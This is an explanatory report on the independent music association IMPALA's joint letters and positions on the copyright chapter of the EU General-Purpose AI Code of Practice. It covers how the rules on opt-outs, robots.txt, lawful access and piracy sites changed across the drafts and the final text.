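# IMPALA's submissions to the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

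## IMPALA, the Code and the public record of its comments

IMPALA, the Independent Music Companies Association, is a Brussels trade body for Europe's independent record labels and other independent music companies. It dates from 2000 and says it represents over 6,000 companies. Between October 2024 and July 2025 it joined a public argument over the copyright chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary text that AI developers can use to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, these developers are "providers", meaning companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks.

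Nearly all of IMPALA's contributions to that argument were joint texts with at least 15 co-signatories. The signatories changed from letter to letter, so "the coalition" means whichever organisations signed the text in question. IMPALA issued a few shorter statements alone, some by its Executive Chair, Helen Smith.

### Why independent labels care about AI training

The clearest account of what IMPALA itself wanted is older than the Code. In a press release, IMPALA's *AI Act* (2023), which came out the day before negotiators met to seek a final deal on the Act, the association called for clear duties on AI developers to respect copyright and to keep detailed records of their training content. It also wanted rightsholders to be able to use those records to find out whether and how a developer had used their works. (A rightsholder is anyone who owns copyright or a related right, such as a label's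 right in its recordings.)

Smith's argument for this was largely commercial. IMPALA's members were keen to do business with AI companies, but a label cannot easily negotiate a licence if it does not know what a developer has copied. By IMPALA's figures, 99% of Europe's music companies are small or medium-sized businesses or self-releasing artists, and few of them are likely to have the means to investigate a training dataset on their own.

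IMPALA says on its standing policy page, *Artificial Intelligence*, that developers need a licence before they train on copyrighted works. It still advises all copyright owners to declare that they reserve their rights, "as an additional guarantee". IMPALA's *AI* (2025), a June notice to members, repeated the advice and supplied draft text for labels to paste onto their websites.

### The legal background

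That extra precaution stems from the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains the exception in *Creative society letters to AI companies* (2024). Under Article 4, anyone may copy works for text and data mining, for any purpose, if the works are lawfully accessible and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved the right. This rights reservation, or opt-out, must take an "appropriate" form, and the directive gives machine-readable means as an example for online content.

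Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act refers back to this opt-out. It requires every provider to put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law and, in particular, to identify and comply with reservations under Article 4(3) of the directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies" (quoted by the web standards body W3C, 2025). The copyright chapter of the Code spells out what such a policy should contain. Article 53(1)(d) separately requires providers to publish a summary of the training content. The AI Office, the European Commission body that organised the drafting of the Code and oversees general-purpose models, prepared a template for that summary outside the Code, but the coalition raised the summary in all of its letters.

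Whether the exception covers the training of generative AI is in dispute. If it does, a label that does not opt out has in effect allowed the copying, and a label that objects needs its opt-out to be valid and developers to obey it. If it does not, the developer needs a licence whether or not the label has opted out. IMPALA holds that the exception does not cover training. The Code assumes that it does, at least as a working assumption, since much of its copyright chapter concerns how to respect opt-outs.

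Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, and signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. The page lists 21 signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the copyright duty. The duty is the same for all providers. The European Commission (2026) stated in a reply to the European Parliament that the AI Office supervises compliance with Article 53 whether or not a provider has signed.

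The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, and Mishcon de Reya adds in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) that it creates no presumption of conformity. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), the two experts responsible for the copyright section, noted in *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the section did not affect the enforcement of EU copyright law. A label could therefore still sue a signatory for infringement.

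### How the drafting worked

The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs instead of writing the Code itself. It also invited interested parties to a plenary, which first met on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes how the plenary split into four working groups and how participants could comment on each draft in meetings or in writing. Working Group 1 covered copyright and transparency. The other three groups covered identifying systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and governing it.

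The chairs presented the first draft on 14 November 2024, and participants had until 28 November to comment, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The second draft followed on 19 December, with a survey that closed on 15 January 2025. The third came out on 11 March, with written feedback due by 30 March, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Commission had planned the final text for May, but it appeared on 10 July. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) pointed out that the third draft was the last one open to consultation, so rightsholders had no formal round in which to comment on the final wording before it came out.

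The AI Office also invited providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs, saying they were the Code's main addressees. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, contrasts this with everyone else's access through the working groups, where participants submitted questions beforehand, voted on them, and could not unmute themselves. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council, later a co-signatory of IMPALA's, asked for a full list of individual participants but never received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen. Corporate Europe Observatory is a partisan source and several of its interviewees are anonymous, but the Commission's page confirms the separate workshops.

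### What can be known about IMPALA's own comments

Participants submitted more than 1,600 responses across the three drafts, according to the AI Office's farewell message in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Most of these responses are not public. COMMUNIA's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the response of an association that defends the public domain, preserves the form for the first round. Respondents chose one of four ratings for each measure, from removing it entirely to leaving it largely unchanged, and could explain themselves in boxes of up to 2,000 characters. Each organisation could submit one response, through a single point of contact, and the AI Office promised to keep it confidential under the rules of the process.

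That promise evidently did not stop participants from publishing their own answers. COMMUNIA did so again in the second round, with *WG 1* (2025). CEPIC, the association of picture agencies and a co-signatory of every joint letter discussed below, posted its feedback on all three drafts.

No response from IMPALA appears to be public. On its web pages, IMPALA describes contributing to the AI Act as part of a wider coalition and being in regular contact with other stakeholders, but does not describe itself as a member of Working Group 1. The best evidence of direct participation is in the joint letters. In January 2025 the coalition referred to its "constructive engagement" in the consultation on the first draft, and in March to "substantive comments" on the earlier drafts. IMPALA may well have filed something, but these statements cover 16 and 38 organisations respectively and do not single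 out any of them. The public record therefore does not establish whether IMPALA had a seat in the working group, whether it answered any of the surveys, or what it wrote if it did. CEPIC's answers cannot be taken as a guide to IMPALA's, because a picture agency and a record label may want different things from an opt-out rule.

### From support to rejection

The joint texts are what remains. The numbers below come from counting the signatory lists.

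| Date | Addressee | Signatories | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 | MEPs, incoming Commissioners, member states | 24 | "Meaningful" implementation of the AI Act |
| 27 January 2025 | Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President of the Commission | 16 | Substantial changes to the second draft |
| 28 March 2025 | None named | 38 | No approval of the third draft without substantial improvements |
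| Undated, after the third draft | Member states' ambassadors to the EU and their deputies | 37 | Temporary removal of the copyright section |
| 30 July 2025 | European Commission | 40 | A new look at the whole implementation package |

The coalition wrote the first of these, which IMPALA published as *Joint letter of creators and rightholders organisations* (2024), before there was a draft of the Code, and the letter does not mention the Code. The coalition praised the AI Act as a "pioneering model" and accused generative AI companies of taking content without permission "on an industrial scale". It asked politicians to make sure that the Act's copyright duties would work in practice, so that a licensing market could develop.

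In a letter to Virkkunen, IMPALA's *Coalition of rightholder organisations share serious concerns about the 2nd draft* (2025), the coalition complained that the text was moving further from the Act's objectives. It objected to efforts clauses, which commit signatories only to trying, to the preference for one technical form of opt-out, and to lighter treatment for smaller AI companies. It said it could not support a process that undermined its own principles, but it also listed changes for the next draft and promised to stay engaged. Kroet's *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* reports a partial answer from officials involved in the drafting, who said the rules had to be abstract because they had to cover many sectors, from music to text.

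Kroet's Euronews report puts the number of organisations at 15, as does CEPIC's *Supporting Transparency and Copyright in AI* (2025), which counts 14 signatories besides CEPIC. IMPALA's page lists 16, perhaps because one joined late. By either count, the group was smaller than in October. Eight organisations had dropped out, most of them bodies for performers, composers, journalists, directors and other individual creators. All eight returned in March, along with 14 newcomers, so their absence probably had more to do with how quickly the letter was produced than with its content.

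The March text, IMPALA's *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025), is the bluntest of the series. The coalition wrote twice that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". Commenting for IMPALA, Smith called the draft "frankly inadmissible". She said the AI Act was meant to foster responsible AI while giving creators and rightholders the tools to enforce their rights: "This draft does neither. We cannot support it." Both she and the coalition were rejecting this particular draft, and the coalition left room for approval after substantial improvements. The timing also suggests that they were objecting to this draft, since the statement appeared two days before written feedback closed and, like the January letter, on the day the AI Office had scheduled a plenary to sum up the round. The Commission told Meyer (2025), for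 *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*, that the Code was a compromise and that it would look at the final draft before deciding on approval.

That spring the coalition also turned to the member states. CEPIC's *Coalition's Mail EU Ambassador and Deputy Permanent Representative* is a template email with a blank for the recipient's name. In it the coalition proposed temporarily removing the copyright section from the final Code, so that the other chapters could go ahead while developers and rightsholders worked on a better text. The coalition accepted that the voluntary Code does not change the law, but its members worried that a party to a lawsuit could cite it as a guide to interpretation, and that the Code's signatories would then have helped to define their own obligations. IMPALA is listed as a signatory of the email, so it can fairly be counted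 as a supporter of the proposal.

A Swedish letter of 28 April 2025 went further, at least in its headline demand. Its 14 signatories, among them the songwriters' collecting society Stim (2025), the broadcaster TV4 and the Swedish branch of the recording industry federation IFPI, asked for the copyright section to be deleted, without the word "temporarily". They gave nearly the same reasons as the email to ambassadors, including the wish for more time to develop a workable text, and said they were acting together with Europe's other creative industries. IMPALA did not sign the letter, so the demand for outright deletion should not be attributed to it.

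Smith's next public comment was more hopeful about the Code. On 20 May 2025, the rightsholders' campaign "Stay True to the Act, Stay True to Culture" held an event in the European Parliament, with Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA among the speakers. In IMPALA's *Creators and industry leaders rally for faithful implementation of AI regulation* (2025), published the next day, she said that IMPALA expected the Code "to provide legal certainty" and the template to deliver a high level of transparency. Without these, she said, labels could not negotiate with "good actors" or enforce their rights against "bad actors".

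The final text of the Code came out on 10 July. IMPALA's first publication afterwards, *EU policymakers urged to #StayTrueToTheAct* (2025), does not mention it. The notice, dated 16 July, promotes a campaign video and repeats the campaign's general requests for control and payment for creators, transparency from AI systems that use their work, and room for both markets to grow.

Two weeks later, IMPALA's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), which had 40 signatories, rejected the Code, the Commission's accompanying guidelines and the template. The signatories denied that the result was a balanced compromise, calling it "a missed opportunity" and "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". They asked the Commission to revisit the package and enforce Article 53 meaningfully, and urged Parliament and the member states to challenge the process. They wrote that the final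 texts did not address their core concerns, but gave little detail and did not go through the copyright chapter measure by measure. Their specific objections therefore have to be taken from the January and March texts, which concerned earlier drafts.

The coalition supported the AI Act throughout, and in July it was still asking the Commission to enforce the Act. IMPALA has since taken a similar position on copyright law. In 2026 comments on a European Parliament report on generative AI, it urged the EU institutions to implement the existing copyright rules and not to reopen them.

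## Which opt-outs AI developers must obey

The copyright directive prescribes no file format or protocol for an opt-out, but a crawler, the program that visits web pages and copies their content, needs a more specific signal. Much of the argument over the copyright chapter was therefore about which forms of opt-out signatories would promise to recognise, and the coalition thought the drafters had favoured the wrong one.

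### How robots.txt compares with other opt-outs

The drafters favoured robots.txt, a text file that a website's operator places at a fixed address on the site. A compliant crawler fetches this file first, looks for the lines addressed to it by name, and stays out of the parts of the site listed there. An operator can ask OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay off the whole site with two lines, one naming the crawler and one disallowing every path. An asterisk in place of the name addresses all crawlers, including those of search engines. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has published a specification of the format.

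A crawler can ignore the file. *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, calls the protocol an "architectural courtesy" and mentions press reports of AI companies bypassing crawling restrictions.

Metadata is stored inside the media file. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, includes a "Data Mining" property in its photo standard, so a photographer can write an opt-out into the image. CEPIC stresses that this information travels with the picture, whereas robots.txt applies to a location on the web. But according to *Copyright & AI*, a technology-industry blog post from the Disruptive Competition Project, platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress files, and anyone can alter it.

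A plain-language declaration is a statement on a web page that the owner reserves its rights. A person understands it at once, but a crawler's operator needs software that can find the page, interpret the wording and work out which recordings the declaration covers.

### The coalition's case against robots.txt

In the January 2025 letter that IMPALA published, the coalition began by arguing that neither the directive nor the AI Act limits the technologies rightsholders may use to opt out. This is true of the operative articles. Recital 18 of the directive is narrower, since it treats only machine-readable means as appropriate for content that is publicly available online. But its examples are metadata and a website's terms and conditions, so it does not favour robots.txt either.

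The coalition then argued that robots.txt is a poor tool for opting out. Rightsholders have to block crawlers one by one, and the method "does not work for all right holders". The coalition did not explain who was left out, but COMMUNIA had already done so in its survey response on the first draft. Only a website's operator can set the file, and the operator is often not the rightsholder. The file cannot deal with embedded media, and it has limited use for music, which mostly circulates outside the open web. Operators also cannot use it to refuse AI training as such. They have to target each crawler, often without knowing which ones exist or what they are for. Using an asterisk to block all crawlers would turn away search engines too.

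COMMUNIA campaigns for the public domain and wanted other parts of the copyright section deleted, so its agreement on this point carries some weight. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) records that several representatives of rightsholders and civil society also criticised the focus on robots.txt at the working group meeting. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) later noted that robots.txt was not designed for reserving rights.

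The coalition therefore concluded that the next draft should not mention robots.txt or, failing that, should make clear that it was only one possible tool. The first request goes further than the argument supports, because obeying robots.txt does not harm a label unless the developer disregards all other opt-outs. COMMUNIA's remedy fits the problem better. It wanted to merge the two relevant sub-measures and hold developers to one standard for all appropriate machine-readable opt-outs.

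The think tank Bruegel had raised the opposite objection three days before the coalition's March statement. Bruegel's *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU’s artificial intelligence copyright* (2025) puts opt-outs at 25% to 30% of all online content and rising. Developers who respect them must either train on less data, which makes their models worse, or pay for licences. Bruegel argued that negotiating with millions of rightsholders would be prohibitively expensive, especially for start-ups, and that training by itself does not hurt rightsholders economically. It also complained that opt-out protocols vary widely, which makes them hard for developers to detect and interpret.

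That last complaint is the most relevant to the coalition's request, because each additional form of opt-out is one more thing for a developer to look for. Most of the other complaints are about the directive, which created the opt-out and which a voluntary code cannot amend. Bruegel recognised this and called for a fundamental revision of EU copyright law.

The coalition should have answered the point about costs better. Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) argues that for small web publishers, making a deal may cost more than the fee it brings in. The same could be true of a small label. Bodies such as Merlin negotiate for many independent labels at once, but Bruegel argues that an intermediary still has to track and value each use. The claim that training causes no economic harm is weaker, since a label that could have sold a licence loses the fee.

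### What the four texts required

All four versions of the Code commit signatories to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. The versions differ more in how they treat other opt-outs.

| Text | robots.txt | Other opt-outs |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 4.1 and 4.3 | Firm commitment | "Best efforts", in line with widely used industry standards, for other machine-readable means |
| Second draft, 2.6 and 2.7 | Firm commitment, as a "minimum measure" | "Best efforts" in proportion to the signatory's size, for other machine-readable means |
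| Third draft, I.2.3 | Firm commitment, including any later version of the standard | "Best efforts", only for protocols that are standardised or generally agreed |
| Final text, 1.3 | Firm commitment, including later versions that the IETF shows to be workable | Firm commitment, only for protocols that are standardised or generally agreed |

Foerg's (2024) summary, *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released*, shows that the first draft already had the two-tier structure. Bristows noted a tension in the draft, which tied best efforts to "widely used industry standards" but also envisaged talks to develop such standards. It was unclear whether any existed.

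The second draft did little to meet the criticism. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) made clear that robots.txt was a minimum, covered opt-outs attached either to a source or to an individual work, and stated that rightsholders could still reserve their rights in any appropriate manner. But the commitment on opt-outs made by means other than robots.txt remained weaker, and now varied with the size of the company.

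The third draft covered fewer opt-out protocols. A protocol had to either come from a cross-industry standard-setting process or be state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks at EU level. The drafters gave metadata attached to a work or to a location as an example of what might qualify.

A related clause covers search results. Record labels that block AI crawlers still want fans to find their sites, and some companies run both a search engine and an AI model. According to Bristows, the first draft required these companies to ensure that blocking a crawler did not make content harder to find. From the second draft onwards, the text only encouraged them to do so. Bruegel objected even to this, arguing that it lets people use a search engine to find content that an AI model may not learn from.

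### Were other methods "ignored or treated as optional"?

In March the coalition complained in the statement on IMPALA's website that robots.txt was still the only opt-out method developers had to recognise. It said other methods were "ignored or treated as optional, in direct contradiction with EU law".

The third draft, by Peukert and Castets-Renard, would have committed signatories to "make best efforts to identify and comply with" qualifying opt-out protocols other than robots.txt. This commitment was weaker than the one for robots.txt, but it was not optional, since a signatory that made no effort would have broken it. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office publishes third draft of EU AI Act-related General-Purpose AI* (2025) also distinguishes robots.txt, which developers had to consider in any case, from other protocols, for which they owed only best efforts.

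"Ignored" is a fair description of what could happen to any opt-out method that did not qualify. The measure did not commit developers to look for a written declaration, or for a metadata format that no recognised process had endorsed. In March 2025 the Commission had not yet opened its consultation on which protocols to recognise, so the category of opt-outs that developers would make an effort to follow was still largely undefined.

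The coalition's claim that the draft contradicted copyright law is harder to sustain, because the draft left that law unchanged and preserved the right to opt out in any appropriate manner. But there was still a significant gap between the Code and the law. *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, uses the best-efforts clause as an example of why following the Code might not be enough to comply with copyright law. The coalition had a better argument under the AI Act, because Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive and does not limit this to certain protocols.

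The final text drops "best efforts" and commits signatories "to identify and comply with" other protocols that qualify. A protocol qualifies if an international or European standardisation organisation has adopted it, or if it is state of the art, technically implementable, widely adopted by rightsholders and generally agreed through the EU-level talks. The commitment is now firmer but not much wider. The coalition's July judgement that the final texts did not address its core concerns is therefore a little harsh on this point, although the firmer commitment will do little for a label until a protocol that suits music qualifies.

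### One recording in three places

Suppose a label's recording appears as an audio file on the label's website, on a subscription streaming service, and in a video that a stranger uploaded to a sharing platform.

A record label controls robots.txt on its own site. Signatories to the Code have committed to obey the file if it names their crawler and disallows the relevant pages. The label has to keep its list of crawlers up to date, because the file won't have a line for any crawler the label doesn't know about. The label can also put an opt-out in an audio file's metadata and post a declaration, but the Code obliges signatories to obey these opt-outs only if the opt-outs use a qualifying protocol.

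A streaming service writes its own robots.txt, so a label can ask for changes but cannot make them. The label's own robots.txt has no effect on the service, because crawlers check the file of the site they are visiting. Metadata helps only if the service keeps it. The recording's main protection on the service is the login. The final Code separately commits signatories not to bypass technical barriers such as paywalls, whether or not anyone has opted out.

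When a stranger uploads a label's recording to a platform, the platform's robots.txt may be the only signal a crawler finds, and the platform sets it in its own interest. The label's metadata was probably lost when the stranger copied the audio or when the platform compressed the video. The label may have declared on its website that it reserves its rights wherever the recording appears, but nothing in the upload links to that declaration. If the platform allows the crawler, the crawler will probably find no reservation by the label. The label could still argue that the developer lacked lawful access, which is a separate condition of the exception.

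### The declaration on a label's website

In June 2025, IMPALA gave its members a draft written declaration. Labels can put it on a separate page linked from their homepage, and IMPALA asked them to report back once they had. Labels that belong to Merlin should still publish their own declaration.

The independent label Mute has published a declaration of this kind, though Mute does not say whose template it used. Mute's *Reservation Of Rights* prohibits machine learning, AI training, scraping and data mining without express permission in advance. It covers everything Mute owns or controls, including content that developers could identify "through publicly available means". It also misprints the directive's number as 2019/70 instead of 2019/790, so a program searching for the correct number would miss the reference, although a lawyer would still understand it.

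The final Code does not require signatories to obey an opt-out written in prose on a web page. Measure 1.3 covers machine-readable protocols that are standardised or generally agreed, and a prose declaration is not one. Labels that relied on the declaration alone would have used the form of opt-out that the Code covers least. However, IMPALA's full guidance is available only to members, and it may well recommend robots.txt too.

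The declaration may still count in law. The final text leaves rightsholders free to opt out by machine-readable means "or by other means", and warns signatories that they may be liable if their policies fall short of national copyright rules. German courts have differed on whether plain language is enough. As Bristows reports, the Regional Court of Hamburg suggested in 2024 that a website's terms of use might be machine-readable. On appeal in December 2025, Hamburg's higher regional court held that the terms in question did not qualify, given what software could do in 2021, when the copying took place. A court applying that reasoning to recent copying could decide differently, since language models can now read such terms easily.

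A label that posted its declaration in June 2025 also could not rely on it against copies made earlier, although Mute's wording prohibits past use as well. The Code's commitment concerns what a crawler finds when it visits. COMMUNIA similarly argued that an opt-out should keep a work out of future training but not oblige a developer to make an existing model "unlearn" the work, which it considered technically infeasible.

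### Why opt out if training needs a licence anyway?

IMPALA's *Artificial Intelligence Rights Reservation* restates the view that developers need a licence whether or not rightsholders opt out. The advice to opt out seems inconsistent with this view, since rightsholders should then have nothing to opt out of.

The main argument is that the text and data mining exception does not cover training, and opting out is a fallback in case a court disagrees. However, a label that opts out risks seeming to concede that the exception applies. Mute addresses this by reserving its rights under Article 4 only "to the extent that this Article would apply", which it disputes.

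IMPALA's view that the law already requires a licence helps to explain why it preferred implementing the existing rules to reopening them when it commented on the European Parliament's report on copyright and generative AI. Parliament adopted the report on 10 March 2026, in a vote covered by Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), Parliament considers the existing framework insufficient to deal with licensing and possible infringements. On IMPALA's view, new legislation offers less than enforcement does. It could also hurt IMPALA, since Bruegel and others would use a reform to widen the exception.

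### Where the opt-out rules stand in late 2026

The Commission has been trying to agree on a list of protocols since the Code came out. Its consultation ran from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, and it plans to review the eventual list at least every two years, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* reports that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement. A workshop followed on 2 June 2026, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). The Disruptive Competition Project wrote in September that participants had disagreed there too and that the Commission had postponed a second workshop. It also complained that the Commission had excluded technology trade associations.

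One disputed candidate is the TDM Reservation Protocol, which lets a publisher attach a yes-or-no flag to a web location. The technology side objects that the protocol adds nothing to robots.txt and could conflict with it, and would rather wait for the IETF. Slides from W3C describe an IETF working group that is developing a vocabulary for AI preferences, which website operators could put into robots.txt. This would let an operator refuse a type of use without listing every crawler. But the operator would still decide, so a record label would gain nothing when its music is on a streaming service or a stranger's page.

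A registry might help there. The Commission told Parliament that it was finalising a study of a registry based on digital fingerprints, which identify a work from its content and so do not depend on metadata. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the study found this particularly useful for AI training, because works often circulate without metadata. The registry would not settle who owns a work or sell licences. A developer would need a copy of the recording to compute its fingerprint, so it would check the registry after crawling and before training.

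None of this had produced an accepted list by 19 October 2026. On that date Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open copyright licences, told the Commission in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was "No agreed standard" and proposed an EU registry of opt-outs. It also complained that even robots.txt is not respected. The submission answered a wider Commission consultation on copyright, which closed on 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

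The EU's highest court may not settle matters soon either. The Commission had told Parliament that the Court of Justice would interpret Article 4 in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November, however, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, recommended that it declare the questions on training inadmissible, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Szpunar still discussed those questions in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), warning that some of his views were provisional. He appears to favour applying the exception to training, which would go against IMPALA's main position and make its fallback more important. His opinion does not bind the Court,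 but if the judges follow his advice on admissibility, they will leave open both whether the exception covers training and what a valid opt-out looks like.

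## What AI developers may collect

The text and data mining exception applies only if the rightsholder has not opted out and the developer has lawful access to the work. A company that breaks into a subscription service cannot rely on the exception, even if the label never opted out. The coalition objected that, under the drafts, developers would only have to promise to try to meet the lawful access condition.

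### Can a promise to try satisfy a legal condition?

In the January letter on IMPALA's website, the coalition said that the directive requires lawful access, while the second draft asked only for "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it. A developer that tries hard but still copies from an unlawful source has not met the directive's condition, so it needs a licence. The coalition added that nobody had discussed such "subjective elements" when the AI Act was negotiated. In March it made the same complaint about the "reasonable efforts" clauses in the third draft.

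The first draft supports the coalition's account that the commitment was later weakened. In that draft, signatories "commit to ensure that they have lawful access" to copyright-protected content. The wording about efforts appeared five weeks later.

The drafters responded in the recitals, the introductory clauses that guide how to read the Code. They wrote that the Code leaves copyright law untouched and that duties should be proportionate, taking account of a provider's size and capacities. The third draft stated the point about copyright law more explicitly, but Slaughter and May thought this changed nothing of substance.

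The first answer is right about copyright lawsuits but less convincing about the AI Act. If the Code requires only effort, the AI Office will mostly check whether developers made an effort.

The drafters could reply that Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy, and a policy is a set of steps. The Chair made roughly this argument when rightsholders asked how developers could comply without full records of their training data. According to *The copyright trap*, an account of the second-draft debate by Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, the Chair conceded that strict data retention was challenging and preferred to emphasise preventing unlawful use from the start. That is a reasonable defence of clauses that require only efforts, provided someone can check the efforts. The second draft had a performance indicator for this, under which larger signatories would document what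 they did to ensure lawful access. The third draft removed all the indicators and did not move this one into the main text.

Proportionality has a basis in Recital 109 of the AI Act, which the second draft quotes in a footnote. The recital allows simpler compliance for smaller providers "without prejudice to Union copyright law". Smaller providers may therefore check their sources differently, but they still need lawful access. The final text is more precise than the second draft because it adjusts for company size only in the commitments that call for "proportionate measures", which do not include those on paywalls and piracy sites.

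### How the collection rules changed

| Text | Lawful access | Piracy sites | Third-party datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Firm commitment to ensure it | "Reasonable measures", such as using a Commission watch list | "Reasonable" due diligence before signing a contract |
| Second draft | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it | "Reasonable and proportionate measures" to exclude "widely known" sites | Reasonable efforts to obtain assurances and test them |
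| Third draft | Firm ban on bypassing technical barriers | "Reasonable efforts" to exclude domains recognised by courts or authorities | Reasonable efforts to find out whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt |
| Final text | Firm ban on bypassing technical barriers, in wider terms | Firm commitment to exclude recognised repeat infringers | None |

### What a ban on bypassing paywalls covers

Measure 2.4 of the second draft applied to all text and data mining for training, however the developer obtained the works. Measure I.2.2 of the third draft replaced it with two steps that apply only to web crawling. Signatories would not circumvent effective technological measures that restrict access, such as paywalls, and would try to avoid piracy domains.

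COMMUNIA welcomed the change because it thought the earlier commitment could lead to a reading of "lawful access" that conflicted with the rest of EU copyright law. The term is hard to apply. Recital 14 of the directive treats content that is freely available online as lawfully accessible, but it is arguable whether that includes an illegal upload that anyone can open. The ban on circumvention uses a definition from a 2001 directive, and an engineer can follow it without deciding who owns a recording.

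The final text, published by the European Commission, extends the ban on circumvention from measures that restrict "access" to measures that restrict "unauthorised acts". The law firm Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that this includes technical means of preventing copying where access is allowed. This would benefit a label that lets visitors stream a track but blocks downloads. Paul Weiss also includes website terms, which fit less easily under a clause about technological measures.

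The ban does not cover recordings that have already lost their technical protection. If a subscriber copies a track from a streaming service and posts it on an open website, a crawler can collect it without bypassing any barrier. Whether that access is lawful depends on where the copy came from, which a crawler cannot determine from the lack of a barrier. In March the coalition complained that the third draft seemed to let developers meet the lawful access requirement just by respecting technical barriers and excluding a short list of piracy sites. The final text partly addresses this complaint. Its recitals name lawful access as a condition of the exception, and it describes the two steps as helping to ensure lawful access, whereas the third draft described them as ensuring it.

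The drafters kept the restriction to crawling despite criticism from COMMUNIA. Its *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) gives the example of Meta, which used BitTorrent, a system for sharing files between users' computers, to download large collections of books that included pirated copies. The piracy measure would not have covered this, because it is not web crawling. COMMUNIA called such effects "probably unintended" and pointed out that Article 53(1)(c) has no special regime for crawling.

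### Which piracy sites signatories must avoid

The first draft asked signatories to take reasonable measures to exclude pirated sources, for example by avoiding websites on the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. In its survey response, COMMUNIA asked the drafters to delete the reference to the list. The list is a staff working document with no legal effect. It names services that stakeholders have reported, with no procedure to confirm the alleged piracy, and its purpose is to encourage those services to act against piracy.

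The list was also poorly suited to crawlers. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The EU Counterfeit Piracy Watch List* (2019), it had eight categories of online service. Some are obvious ones to exclude, such as unlicensed download shops and stream-ripping sites, which turn streams into files. But it also covered advertising networks and hosting providers such as Cloudflare, and a developer could hardly avoid every website that uses Cloudflare.

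The second draft replaced the watch list with three criteria. A site had to be "widely known", offer infringing content on a commercial scale and have no substantial legitimate uses. Signatories were encouraged to consider exclusion lists from public authorities, but a site could meet the criteria without being on one. This was flexible but vague, since the draft did not specify among whom a site had to be widely known.

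The third draft's commitment on pirate sites covered only those that a court or public authority in the EU or the wider European Economic Area had recognised as such. Rights Alliance, a Swedish anti-piracy group, objected in its comment *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* (2025) that this let AI services scrape every other pirate site. Because there are so many sites and court proceedings take so long, it argued, developers could get essentially all books, music and films without paying. "Let" is too strong, because the Code cannot authorise infringement, but the group was right that signatories would have made no commitment about those other sites.

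The final text requires signatories to exclude websites that courts or authorities recognise as "persistently and repeatedly infringing" on a commercial scale. The requirement is no longer limited to reasonable efforts. It also no longer covers only sites without substantial legitimate uses, so hosting some lawful material does not exempt a site that a court has found to infringe persistently. The Code provides for a public EU web page linking to the relevant national lists.

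Culture Action Europe asked in *Final AI Code of Practice Published* whether only listed sites would count as piracy. As the Code is worded, the duty not to crawl a site applies once a court or authority has recognised it as a piracy site, and the list is an aid to compliance. A signatory that crawled a recognised but unlisted site would still have a plausible excuse.

### A pirate music site that no court has ruled on

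Suppose a new website offers an independent label's albums as free downloads. It has no paywall, its robots.txt allows every crawler, and no court or authority has reviewed it.

The first draft would have required a signatory to take reasonable measures against pirated sources in general, and using the watch list was only one way to do so. Under the second draft, the site was probably too new to be "widely known", but the signatory would still have had to make reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access. Neither draft guaranteed that a crawler would avoid the site, but both contained obligations the label could have cited.

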